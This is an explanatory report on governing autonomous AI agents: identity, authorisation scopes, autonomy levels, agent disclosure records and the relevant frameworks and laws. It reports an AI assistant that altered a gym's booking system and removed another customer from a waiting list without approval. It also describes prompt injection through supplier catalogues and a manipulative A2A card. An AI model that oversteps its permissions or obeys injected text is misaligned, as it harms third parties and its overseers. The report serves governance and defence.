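# Governing autonomous AI agents: identity, levels of autonomy and authorisation scopes

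## What does governing an AI agent require knowing?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, update databases and buy goods, and some agents start or call other agents to do part of a job. Governing an agent requires knowing which agent it is and who is responsible for it, how freely it acts, and what it is allowed to access or change. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed a separate instrument for each of these.

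Nobody has settled exactly where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as commonly having some ability to plan, decide and act independently over multiple steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria to select the 30 products it documents. Among other requirements, a system had to be able to make at least three calls to outside tools reliably on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions, which rules out chatbots that only converse.

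### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. The model alone cannot change anything outside the conversation. Developers turn it into an agent by adding components, and IMDA's list of these includes instructions, memory and tools. Instructions are written in plain language and set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or from outside sources. Tools let the agent write to a file, query a database or make a payment.

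The parts work in a loop. The model receives the instructions and the user's request, and outputs a plan and a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next step, and so on until the task ends. Engineers have begun to call this software the "harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats it as an object of governance in its own right, because a model uses tools, keeps track of its work and has effects outside itself through the harness.

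Knowing which model an agent runs on reveals rather little about the agent. One agent may only be able to read a price list, while another running on the same model can empty a bank account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* argues that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, and that the same agent can access different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. Anthropic sells models and so has some interest in spreading responsibility over the other layers, but the point stands.

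### Why acting differs from answering

When a chatbot causes harm, it often does so through a person who acts on its output. Staufer and colleagues give the example of someone who deploys malicious code that a model wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website.

In a small case from August 2026, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, according to an ABC News report cited by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step its user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. A chatbot asked how to get into a full class would have given advice that the user could ignore, whereas this assistant took a waiting-list place from someone who had no dealings with it. To put things right,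 the gym would need to know whose assistant this was, whether a person had approved the change, and why its own system had allowed it.

Some actions are harder to undo than others. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. An agent's speed adds to the risk, because it may finish an unauthorised action before any overseer notices.

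### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an employee spend up to $1,000 per order. The employee asks an AI purchasing agent to reorder office supplies for no more than $500. The agent checks what is running low, compares suppliers, fills a basket and pays.

The employee is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company is the deployer: the organisation that puts an agent to use and answers for it. IMDA's position is that deployers, and the people who oversee agents, remain accountable for what the agents do, however little anyone foresaw the particular action. (Security engineers use "principal" in another sense, for anything that has its own identity in a computer system. An agent can be a principal in that sense.)

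As a rule of thumb, IMDA holds that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. The employee may therefore set the agent's spending ceiling at $500, but not at $1,500. With a $500 ceiling, the agent may not place an $800 order, even though the employee could.

### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Computer security splits the question of access into parts that everyday speech runs together. Checking in to a hotel involves all of them.

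Identification means saying which agent this is. A hotel guest does this by giving a surname at reception, though anyone who knows the surname could give it. Authentication means proving that the agent is the one it claims to be. At the hotel, the guest hands over a passport and the clerk compares the photograph with the guest's face. Authorisation means deciding what an identified agent may access or do. The hotel does this with a key card that opens only the guest's own room, and only until Friday.

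The purchasing agent goes through the same steps. It sends an identifier with its order and uses a secret cryptographic key to prove that the identifier is its own. The receiving system can check this proof. The company's payment system then looks up whether the agent may place an order of this size.

Each step raises its own difficulties when an agent takes the place of a person. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list them as open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For identification, they ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should stay fixed or last only as long as a task. For authentication, they ask how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. For authorisation, they ask how to apply least privilege, the rule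 that an agent gets only the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the task will need. This last question looks like the hardest, because an agent decides what to do as it goes, whereas an engineer can usually list in advance the files that a conventional payroll program will open.

An agent can be correctly identified and authenticated and still do damage if its authorisation is badly set. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves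 payments, which the audit log records as normal activity by a trusted agent. The organisation's mistake was in authorisation, and the fraud was harder to spot because the agent's identity was accurate.

Conversely, if the company limits its purchasing agent to $500 an order but leaves the agent's secret key in a shared folder, a thief can use the key to place orders of up to $500 until someone notices.

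### Action-space and autonomy

People often use the word "autonomous" for two further ideas, action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses two examples to distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can do. The first agent can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of a user's application and works through large volumes of sums without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power. The second agent has many more tools but less autonomy, because it stops to ask its user for feedback before it continues. Feng and colleagues call what an agent can do its "agency", meaning the capacity to form an intention and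 carry it out. IMDA's term, "action-space", is narrower and more practical because it refers to something an administrator can set.

The purchasing agent could take either form. The company might let it read suppliers' catalogues and draft a basket every night unsupervised, but give it no means of paying. Or the company might give it a payment card and unrestricted access to every supplier's website, but require the employee to approve each order.

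The distinction matters because, in IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions and the ease of reversing them affect how bad a failure would be, while autonomy affects how likely a failure is. Taking away the payment card limits the possible damage. Adding an approval step makes that damage less likely but doesn't reduce its possible size, and it helps only if the employee reads the orders. IMDA warns that people who must continuously approve actions grow tired of alerts and come to trust the system too much.

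Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

In practice, the distinction is less clear than in the calculator example. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool and can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. A reader would learn very little about such an agent's action-space from a list of its tools, because the list would have only one entry. A small action-space is not always safe, either. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that causes later steps in a supply chain to order too much or too little stock. An agent that can only report numbers may still do harm if another agent makes purchases based on them.

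### Three instruments

An agent disclosure record helps identify an agent by stating, in a structured form, what it is, who answers for it and what it can do. An autonomy level grades how far the agent acts without human involvement, and Feng and colleagues propose five such levels. An authorisation scope specifies what the agent may access. It is a named set of permissions attached to the agent's credential, which is often an access token that the agent presents to a service.

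For the office supplies, the record would name the company and the department responsible for the agent. The level would show whether the employee has to approve the order. The scope would permit orders from office suppliers and, if the payment system supports such a limit, cap them at $500. A supplier that had only the scope would know that the order was permitted but might not know whom to contact if the delivery failed.

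*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the strongest convergence so far on attribution, the tracing of actions to a particular agent, which developers increasingly handle with agent-specific credentials. It finds methods for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature. However, what companies do is still some way behind what specialists agree on.

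### The trouble with a shared login

The quickest way to set up the purchasing agent is to give it the employee's own password. The supplier's website and the company's accounts will then both record an order from the employee. If the order turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from those records whether the employee or the agent placed it, or whether the employee reviewed it before payment. The agent also has the employee's permissions, which allow orders of up to $1,000. Its own $500 limit exists only as a sentence in its instructions, so if the model misreads that sentence, an order for $900 goes through. IMDA advises organisations to prefer access controls that block an action over prompts that tell the agent not to take it.

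A service account, which belongs to a program or department rather than a person, is no better if several agents share it. The log then shows that a program placed the order, but not which one. The account also needs enough permissions for the most demanding agent, and the others get those permissions too. If one agent misbehaves, the company can cut it off only by changing a credential that the rest depend on.

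*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. In it, 43% of organisations said that their agents used shared or generic service accounts, 31% said that agents ran under a human user's identity, and only 36% said that they gave agents a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because many organisations do several of these at once. In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need.

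The survey deserves some caution. It drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The best-known figure is also weaker than it sounds. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), bases its headline on the 68% who could not "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. Some of them may be able to do so fairly well, and 69% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever triggered them. The figures on shared and borrowed accounts are probably more reliable, because respondents were reporting an arrangement rather than a degree of confidence.

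Giving the purchasing agent its own account would correct the record of who placed the order, but it would not by itself lower the limit to $500 or require anyone to check the basket. In the six agencies' scenario, the procurement agent had a trusted identity, and the attacker used it.

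## Which frameworks cover agent identity and authority, and are any binding?

Since 2025, two public bodies and two private organisations have issued frameworks on how to identify AI agents and how much authority to give them. All of these frameworks are voluntary, although laws written for other purposes apply to some of what a company's agents do.

The framework from Singapore's IMDA gives the most detailed practical advice on identity. It appeared in January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

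In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two efforts under way. Booth and colleagues wrote their concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. In February 2026, NIST also announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a broader programme that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

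Private organisations have made two contributions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) is a report on evaluating and governing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework (2026) applies a security principle, trusting nothing by default, to agents.

| Framework | Disclosure records | Autonomy levels | Authorisation scopes | Open identity problems | Legal force and status |
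|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Partly: an internal catalogue of agents, and disclosures from vendors | Yes: four degrees of human involvement | Yes, in detail | Names three | Voluntary; version 1.5, open to revision |
| Booth and colleagues | Asks what information an identity needs | No scale | Asks how to set and update them | Its main subject | None; draft for comment |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | No format of its own | No scale | Through the standards it supports | A research topic | Voluntary; programme under way |
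| World Economic Forum | Partly: a set of traits for describing an agent | Yes, separately from authority | In general terms, as authority | Looks ahead to systems of many agents | None; published report |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Partly: identity, owner and purpose | Yes: four levels | Yes, as limits on where an agent may go | Not its focus | None; open specification |

The Forum and the Alliance mostly help an organisation decide how much freedom an agent should have. IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy draws on the Forum's report. The Alliance bases its levels on job grades. A new agent starts as an "intern" that may only observe and report, and gains freedom as it builds a good record. Singapore and NIST cover the mechanics of identity in more depth.

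### Singapore's practices

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically to the organisation, its user or another agent. For the purchasing agent, this means a key that no other program holds.

The organisation should also tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent alone looks like a weak choice. It can stop the purchasing agent or correct its basket, but nobody can discipline it or recover money from it, so the company would also need to record which people are responsible for it. IMDA holds deployers accountable in any case, but an outsider with a complaint has to find the deployer first.

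IMDA also wants the records to show in what capacity an agent acted. Suppose the purchasing agent reorders printer paper every month on the company's standing instructions, and orders other things only when an employee asks. If someone disputes an invoice, the log should show whether the agent was following the standing instructions or acting for a particular employee. A unique identity isn't enough to show this, because the agent uses the same one for both kinds of order.

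One central system should issue all these identities and keep track of them and their permissions. IMDA worries about "agent sprawl", in which a company accumulates agents that nobody manages. An employee might set up an agent and leave the company a year later, with the agent's key still working but forgotten. If the central system lists the agent, the company can find it and remove its identity.

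On authority, IMDA recommends least privilege by default, with permissions that are limited in scope, expire after a set time or session, and generally do not pass from one agent to another. Agents should also have an explicit way to request more permissions. Without one, if the office supplies come to $520 and exceed the purchasing agent's limit, it can only give up or look for a way round the limit.

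The agent's permissions may come from its role or task, from the person using it, or from both. The organisation should keep a clear record of whatever a person grants. IMDA's rule that nobody should grant more authority than they hold is easy to apply to spending but harder to apply to information, especially when some permissions come from the agent's role. The purchasing agent may need to read confidential supplier contracts to compare prices, and its summary could then reveal to the employee information they aren't allowed to look up. Booth and colleagues raise a similar problem: when an agent combines data from several sources, who decides how sensitive the combination is, and whether the user may see it?

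IMDA has applied its framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat programs such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw launched with few security controls and permissive default settings. In its May 2026 guidance, IMDA advises organisations to give it dedicated identities and credentials, to use several narrow agents instead of one "all-powerful" agent, and to keep it off devices that hold sensitive data. IMDA also advises them to have the agent attempt forbidden actions before deployment, to check that the restrictions work. This test is worth copying elsewhere, because an administrator can easily write a limit that the software never enforces.

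IMDA gathered the practices it describes from government agencies and companies, and illustrates them with company case studies. The practices are therefore good evidence of what careful organisations do, but weaker evidence that these measures prevent harm.

### The gaps that Singapore admits

IMDA presents these practices as interim measures, because existing identity systems do not handle agents robustly. It identifies three gaps.

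Current authorisation systems typically use static scopes, which an administrator fixes before the task begins. IMDA thinks agents in more complex settings need finer permissions that can change with the context, the risk and the goal of the task. For example, a static scope might let the purchasing agent order from three approved suppliers, and it would still allow orders from all three after one of them reported a break-in.

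Authentication systems are usually designed for one person per login, which doesn't fit an agent that serves a whole department. One colleague may be allowed to spend $1,000 and another nothing, yet the same agent logs in for both.

The remaining gap is recursive delegation, in which an agent starts sub-agents that may start others. The purchasing agent could pass the price comparison to a sub-agent, which could call another to read the suppliers' catalogues. Someone then has to work out whose authority the last sub-agent is using.

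IMDA's advice that authority should generally be non-transferable fits awkwardly with a design its framework describes as common, in which a supervising agent calls specialist agents. A company can avoid the conflict by giving each specialist its own permissions, and IMDA counts such separation as an advantage of using several agents. But the company must then know beforehand which specialists the job will need, which may not be possible if the agent plans as it goes.

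Vendors and standards groups are working on these gaps. IMDA cites Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud, which have extended their workplace identity systems to agents. It also cites the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools, which now uses OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. These efforts mostly extend systems built for people and conventional programs.

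### What NIST asks

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions and commits NIST to very little. Besides the questions about identifiers, keys and least privilege, they ask whether an organisation should tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. They also ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey what it intends to do, and how to handle authority it holds on someone else's behalf.

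NIST also asks how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and how to achieve "non-repudiation", which means having enough evidence that a party cannot later deny an action or its approval. Another question concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a purchasing agent might find an instruction in a supplier's catalogue to order the most expensive chairs. The agent's credentials would still be valid if it followed that instruction, so NIST also asks how to limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

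The NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with working examples built in its laboratories. Booth and colleagues suggest three settings: agents that help office staff, agents that analyse security information, and agents that write and release software. They leave out systems that use a language model alone or only add retrieved documents to its input.

They also leave out external agents from untrusted sources, because an enterprise has more control over its own agents and the systems they use, and can see them better. A later phase may cover public-facing agents and those belonging to individuals. This limit is sensible for building a demonstration, but it excludes the situation in which identity matters most to outsiders. The office supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent did not issue the agent's key and cannot look the agent up in the buyer's catalogue. The gym whose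 booking system a customer's assistant altered was in much the same position.

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). That number measures interest, not how far the respondents agreed.

SpruceID (2026), which sells digital identity technology, proposed that an agent's identity should include the organisation that owns it, the hardware and software it runs on, its permissions, and a chain of delegation leading back to a responsible legal person. This is stricter than Singapore's practice, under which the chain could stop at a supervising agent or a department. It would also be harder to maintain, because the record would need updating whenever the owner moved the agent to another server or changed its permissions.

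At about the same time, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on agent security in general, issuing its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of the filings, agent identity with scoped credentials was among the most frequent concrete requests there too, as was a "deterministic" enforcement layer, meaning controls that apply fixed rules and do not depend on the model's judgement.

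### What NIST has settled since

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, responded to the comments in NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. The post says agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates the agent. It describes people handing their own credentials to agents as common, and calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. NIST and Singapore agree on this point.

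The post also criticises running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, as many developers like to do. This has the same faults as a shared login and makes a central catalogue hard to keep. NIST suggests confining such an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run code but reach little else.

Human approval also has a loophole. MCP lets an agent ask its user for more input partway through a task, such as when an instruction is unclear. An agent can use the same feature to ask for the user's password, then impersonate them if they provide it. MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way.

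For agents inside a company, NIST thinks existing standards provide a good starting point, including short-lived tokens that work only with a particular service. It is less confident about consumers' agents. A business has little or no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and it may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent their password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says the work is in its early phases.

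Some commenters on the post thought it did not go far enough. One pointed out that a service grants authorisation at a single moment, but an agent may later change tools, call another agent or find a different route to its goal. The agent could then drift from what its user authorised, even if every identity and permission along the way was valid. Another commenter, from the security company Atsign, argued that people take insecure shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and added, "You do not fix that with guidance." Atsign sells an alternative, but the objection applies to every voluntary framework. NIST partly accepts it, concluding in the post that the secure path will also have to be the easy one for consumers.

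In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, apparently from a draft recommended in the August post. They apply to tokens in general, including those that agents carry. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth (2026) with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, followed on 27 October as the sequel on principles of durable agent design announced in the August post. It is a blog post, and its tenets have no more legal force than the August advice.

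The demonstration is still being planned. In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The NCCoE had released a summary of the responses and replaced the fixed comment period with continuous feedback, but it had not yet released a draft project description. NIST has answered some of its own questions in blog posts, but the practice guide that would show companies how to carry out the answers does not yet exist.

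### What the law requires

None of these frameworks creates a legal duty. IMDA lists practices that organisations "should consider", NIST is still gathering comments, and neither the World Economic Forum nor the Cloud Security Alliance can make law.

Contracts can give the same practices some legal force. IMDA advises organisations that buy agents to ask vendors for narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor cannot supply them, the buyer should consider another product or limit what the agent can access. If a contract includes such a requirement, the vendor owes that duty to the buyer, but owes nothing under the contract to a third party such as the gym.

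Some existing statutes bind the people behind agents. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets two parties' programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so the order for office supplies could bind the company even though the employee never looked at the basket. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A shared login makes attribution harder to prove. Neither law requires the company to give its agent an identifier or a spending limit.

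The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general, which includes most agents. Apart from its rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, its most relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. When these duties take effect, they will require automatic logs, human oversight and registration in an EU database. But the registration describes a product, so if two employers gave the same recruiting agent very different permissions, its entry would not show the difference.

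EU law on electronic identification is even further from giving agents their own identities. It defines such identification as representing a natural or legal person, and an AI agent is neither. The scheme can therefore identify the employee or the company, but it cannot separately identify the agent acting for them.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to file their algorithms with the regulator if their services are open to the public and could sway public opinion. This binding requirement creates a record of the provider and its service, but a shop that receives an order would not learn from that record whose agent placed the order or how much the agent was allowed to spend.

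The US statute on federal information security defines an incident partly by the absence of lawful authority, which fits a break-in better than a mistake by an agent with valid permissions. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both argued, in filings to NIST's January consultation, that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked NIST for frameworks that would let an organisation reconstruct such a failure and assign responsibility for it. By Kotz's account of their comments, this would require durable logs that distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did.

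Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

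## What does an agent disclosure record contain, and can it be relied on?

There is no single standard for an agent disclosure record, and the competing formats differ in what they describe and who is meant to read them. The best known is probably the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 as a common way for agents to find and call one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID directory automatically lists agents built with Microsoft's tools, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). *AICID* (2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers.

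The term "agent card" has more than one meaning. It originally meant a document about risk and responsibility. In A2A, it is a file that other agents read before they send it work. Staufer and colleagues use the term for the entries in their index of products. An agent can therefore have a card even if no one has recorded who is responsible for it.

### Where the idea came from

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that society cannot manage the risks of agents without knowing who uses them, where, why and how. They proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's more significant outputs, such as purchases, and attaching further information, which they called an agent card, to the identifier.

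Their card would cover the underlying system, including test results and past incidents. It would also describe the particular agent, with its goal, tools and permissions, and name the people and companies behind it, from the user to the provider of computing power. Some entries would be hard to fill in. The agent's goal, for example, includes both what the user specified and what the system "appears to be achieving", and someone would have to watch the agent work to record the second part. Chan and colleagues accept that fuller cards cost more to compile and intrude more on users, and they suggest that the detail should increase with the risk of the activity.

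A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the identifier in more depth. Its proposed ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes, which can be any facts worth attaching to the ID. The string refers to an "instance", roughly one chat session with one user. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

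Each instance needs its own identifier because two sessions with the same product can behave quite differently if their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. If the purchasing agent reads a catalogue containing malicious instructions on Tuesday, an investigator needs to find Tuesday's session. Existing labels are not enough for this. A user account groups together everything one person's agents do, and the token that a program presents to one service cannot identify it at another. A system card, a developer's published report on the capabilities and risks of a model or product, does not identify any particular agent.

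Chan and colleagues would begin with a few attributes for each agent: a system card, a database of incidents, and links to any agents that started it or that it started. In their example, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make phone calls. If the telephone company stored each sub-agent's ID with the call, the police could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They acknowledge that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time, and that the scammer could choose companies that do not issue them.

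### The Agent2Agent card, field by field

A2A addresses the narrower problem of how one agent finds a suitable agent to hand a task to and learns how to reach it. An organisation that offers an agent publishes a card, a small structured text file, at a standard address on its website. The calling agent fetches the file and decides whether to send the task, with no person checking the card.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, eight of which are required. Three of the required fields are a name, a plain-language description and a version number. "Supported interfaces" lists the web addresses for calling the agent, in order of preference. "Capabilities" covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send progress updates. Two more fields give the default formats for input and output, such as text or images. The eighth lists the agent's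 skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and keywords. An office supplier's card might list the skills "check stock" and "take an order".

The optional fields hold the provider's name and website, a link to documentation, an icon, and any digital signatures. Two more optional fields specify how a caller must authenticate itself and which permissions it needs.

Those permissions belong to the caller, not the agent. The card has no field for what the agent may access or spend, the model, the test results or the person responsible. It also has no unique identifier, and any number of agents may share a name. The provider field is optional, so a card can meet the standard without naming any organisation.

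The designers left these things out deliberately. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol for "independent, potentially opaque" agent systems that work together without access to each other's internals, so a supplier can sell through its agent without revealing which model it uses. An agent can also declare extensions or offer a fuller card to authenticated callers. An organisation could put ownership and test results there, but callers can't count on finding them. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines a shorter version for one of Google's own services, with only five fields, which leaves out both the provider and the signatures.

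A2A cards also describe the agents that receive tasks. The office supplier could publish a card for its ordering agent for the purchasing agent to read, but the purchasing agent, as the caller, would not need its own card to place an order. The customer's assistant that altered the gym's booking system was also a caller, so the gym could not have expected to find a card for it.

Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million registered web domains and found 310 valid cards. Their search could not reach private company networks, where many A2A agents probably run. Two annotators read all 310 and, after settling ten disagreements, judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

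The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description looked like ordinary marketing but said that, for such tools, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would dismiss this, but it could sway a language model much as a prompt injection does. The annotators judged only the text of the cards, so the 282 cards they labelled benign may still contain false claims about what the agents do.

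### The Cloud Security Alliance's requirements

The Agentic Trust Framework from the Cloud Security Alliance covers an organisation's own agents and has five identity requirements:

- a globally unique identifier for each agent instance, which never changes
- cryptographic credentials bound to that identity
- clear documentation of who owns the agent and who is responsible for running it
- a statement of its intended use
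- a machine-readable list of the capabilities it claims to have

The ownership requirement fills the largest gap in the A2A card. The statement of intended use also helps, because it gives an auditor something to compare with the logs. If an agent meant to buy office supplies starts buying gift cards, the auditor can see that something is wrong even though every order is under $500.

The capabilities in the last requirement are only claims, and the Cloud Security Alliance relies on monitoring an agent's behaviour instead. Limits on what the agent may do come under a separate heading, access control, so the identity record alone would not show the $500 ceiling. It would not show the model either. *AICID* requires the base model, its version and a linked human operator, but its other fields are for papers and datasets. The 2024 proposal for agent cards covers nearly everything, but it is a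 list of suggestions that software cannot read.

### A record for the purchasing agent

The record below combines fields from these proposals. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Does it change? | Whose word is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | PA-0417-2291 | Fixed | The company issues it |
| Public key | Key 3 | Fixed until the company replaces it | Anyone can test it |
| Deployer | Harbour Foods Ltd | Fixed | Anyone can check the company register |
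| Owner and contact | Procurement department, with a telephone number | Goes stale when the company reorganises | The company's, but a phone call tests it |
| Purpose | Reorder office supplies | Fixed unless the company gives the agent a new job | Only the company's |
| Model | Model M, version 4.2 | Goes stale with each update | Only the vendor's |
| Tools | Stock list, supplier catalogues, payment card | Goes stale when anyone adds a tool | Only the company's |
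| Spending limit | $500 per order | Goes stale when the company changes it | The company's; the payment system holds the real limit |
| Human involvement | An employee approves each order | Goes stale when the company changes the setting | Only the company's |
| Testing | Vendor tested the spending limit in March 2026, on model version 4.1 | Goes stale with each update | Only the vendor's |
| Incidents | None reported | Goes stale with the next incident | Only the company's |
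| Last updated | 2 November 2026 | Changes with each edit | Only the company's |

The testing entry is already out of date, because the vendor tested version 4.1 and the agent now runs on version 4.2. Nobody has lied, and most errors in such records will probably arise in this way. Chan and colleagues give a real example: by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the GPT-4 system card. A minor update may not be harmless, either. IMDA recommends formal change management for agents because small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. (At what point a change makes it a different agent altogether is a harder question.)

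An outdated spending limit in the record could do more harm than a blank one. The payment system enforces the limit, and someone may raise it there from $500 to $1,000 without updating the record. A manager who checks only the record will then think the company is better protected than it is.

Some designs try to limit the problem of outdated records. The NANDA Index, a proposed decentralised directory, keeps each agent's permanent identifier in a small index and its changeable details in a separate signed document called AgentFacts. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory, modelled on the internet's domain name system, that records when each agent was registered and renewed. These dates show when an entry is old, but a recent entry may still be wrong.

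The sample record also needs information from several parties, so whoever compiles it has to rely on someone else's claims for part of it. The company knows the spending limit, the vendor knows what it tested, and only the model's developer knows how it trained the model. Staufer and colleagues describe this division of knowledge in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

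### From a bare claim to attestation

A record can have four grades of backing, starting with none. If the company only publishes the sample record on a web page, a supplier who reads it can't be sure who wrote it. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, an attacker who alters or replaces an unsigned A2A card could direct calls to a different computer, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

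Signing a record makes tampering detectable. The company's software first puts the text into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same characters. It then computes a signature from those characters using a private key that only the company holds. The supplier checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed $500 to $5,000 since the record was signed.

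A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the holder is Harbour Foods. As Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide published by the foundation that now governs the protocol, "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". In A2A the signature can come with a web address for the public key, so a fraudster with a lookalike website could sign a false card, supply the matching key and pass the check. The supplier has to establish by some other route that the key belongs to a company it is willing to deal with. A2A also makes both signing and checking optional, so even a signed card gives no protection to a caller that doesn't check the signature.

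Even with the right key, a signature proves only who made a claim. If the agent has placed three wrong orders and the company still writes "None reported" under incidents, the signature will be valid. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues likewise note that an A2A card can be both authentic and deceptive. The signature can still help in a dispute, because the company would find it hard to deny having made the claim.

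Anyone who can read a signed record can also copy it and present it as their own, an attack that Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. The sample record includes a public key to prevent this. The supplier can send the agent a random number and ask it to sign the number with the matching private key, which an impostor who has copied only the record cannot do.

The next grade is a third-party check, in which someone outside the company and the vendor examines the agent and signs a statement of the result. An auditor might ask the purchasing agent to place fifty orders above its limit and report how many went through. A supplier would then know that a named outsider ran a particular test on a particular date. The statement's value depends on the auditor's competence and on who paid for the work. Feng and colleagues have proposed a check of this kind, autonomy certificates, which would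 certify an agent's autonomy level.

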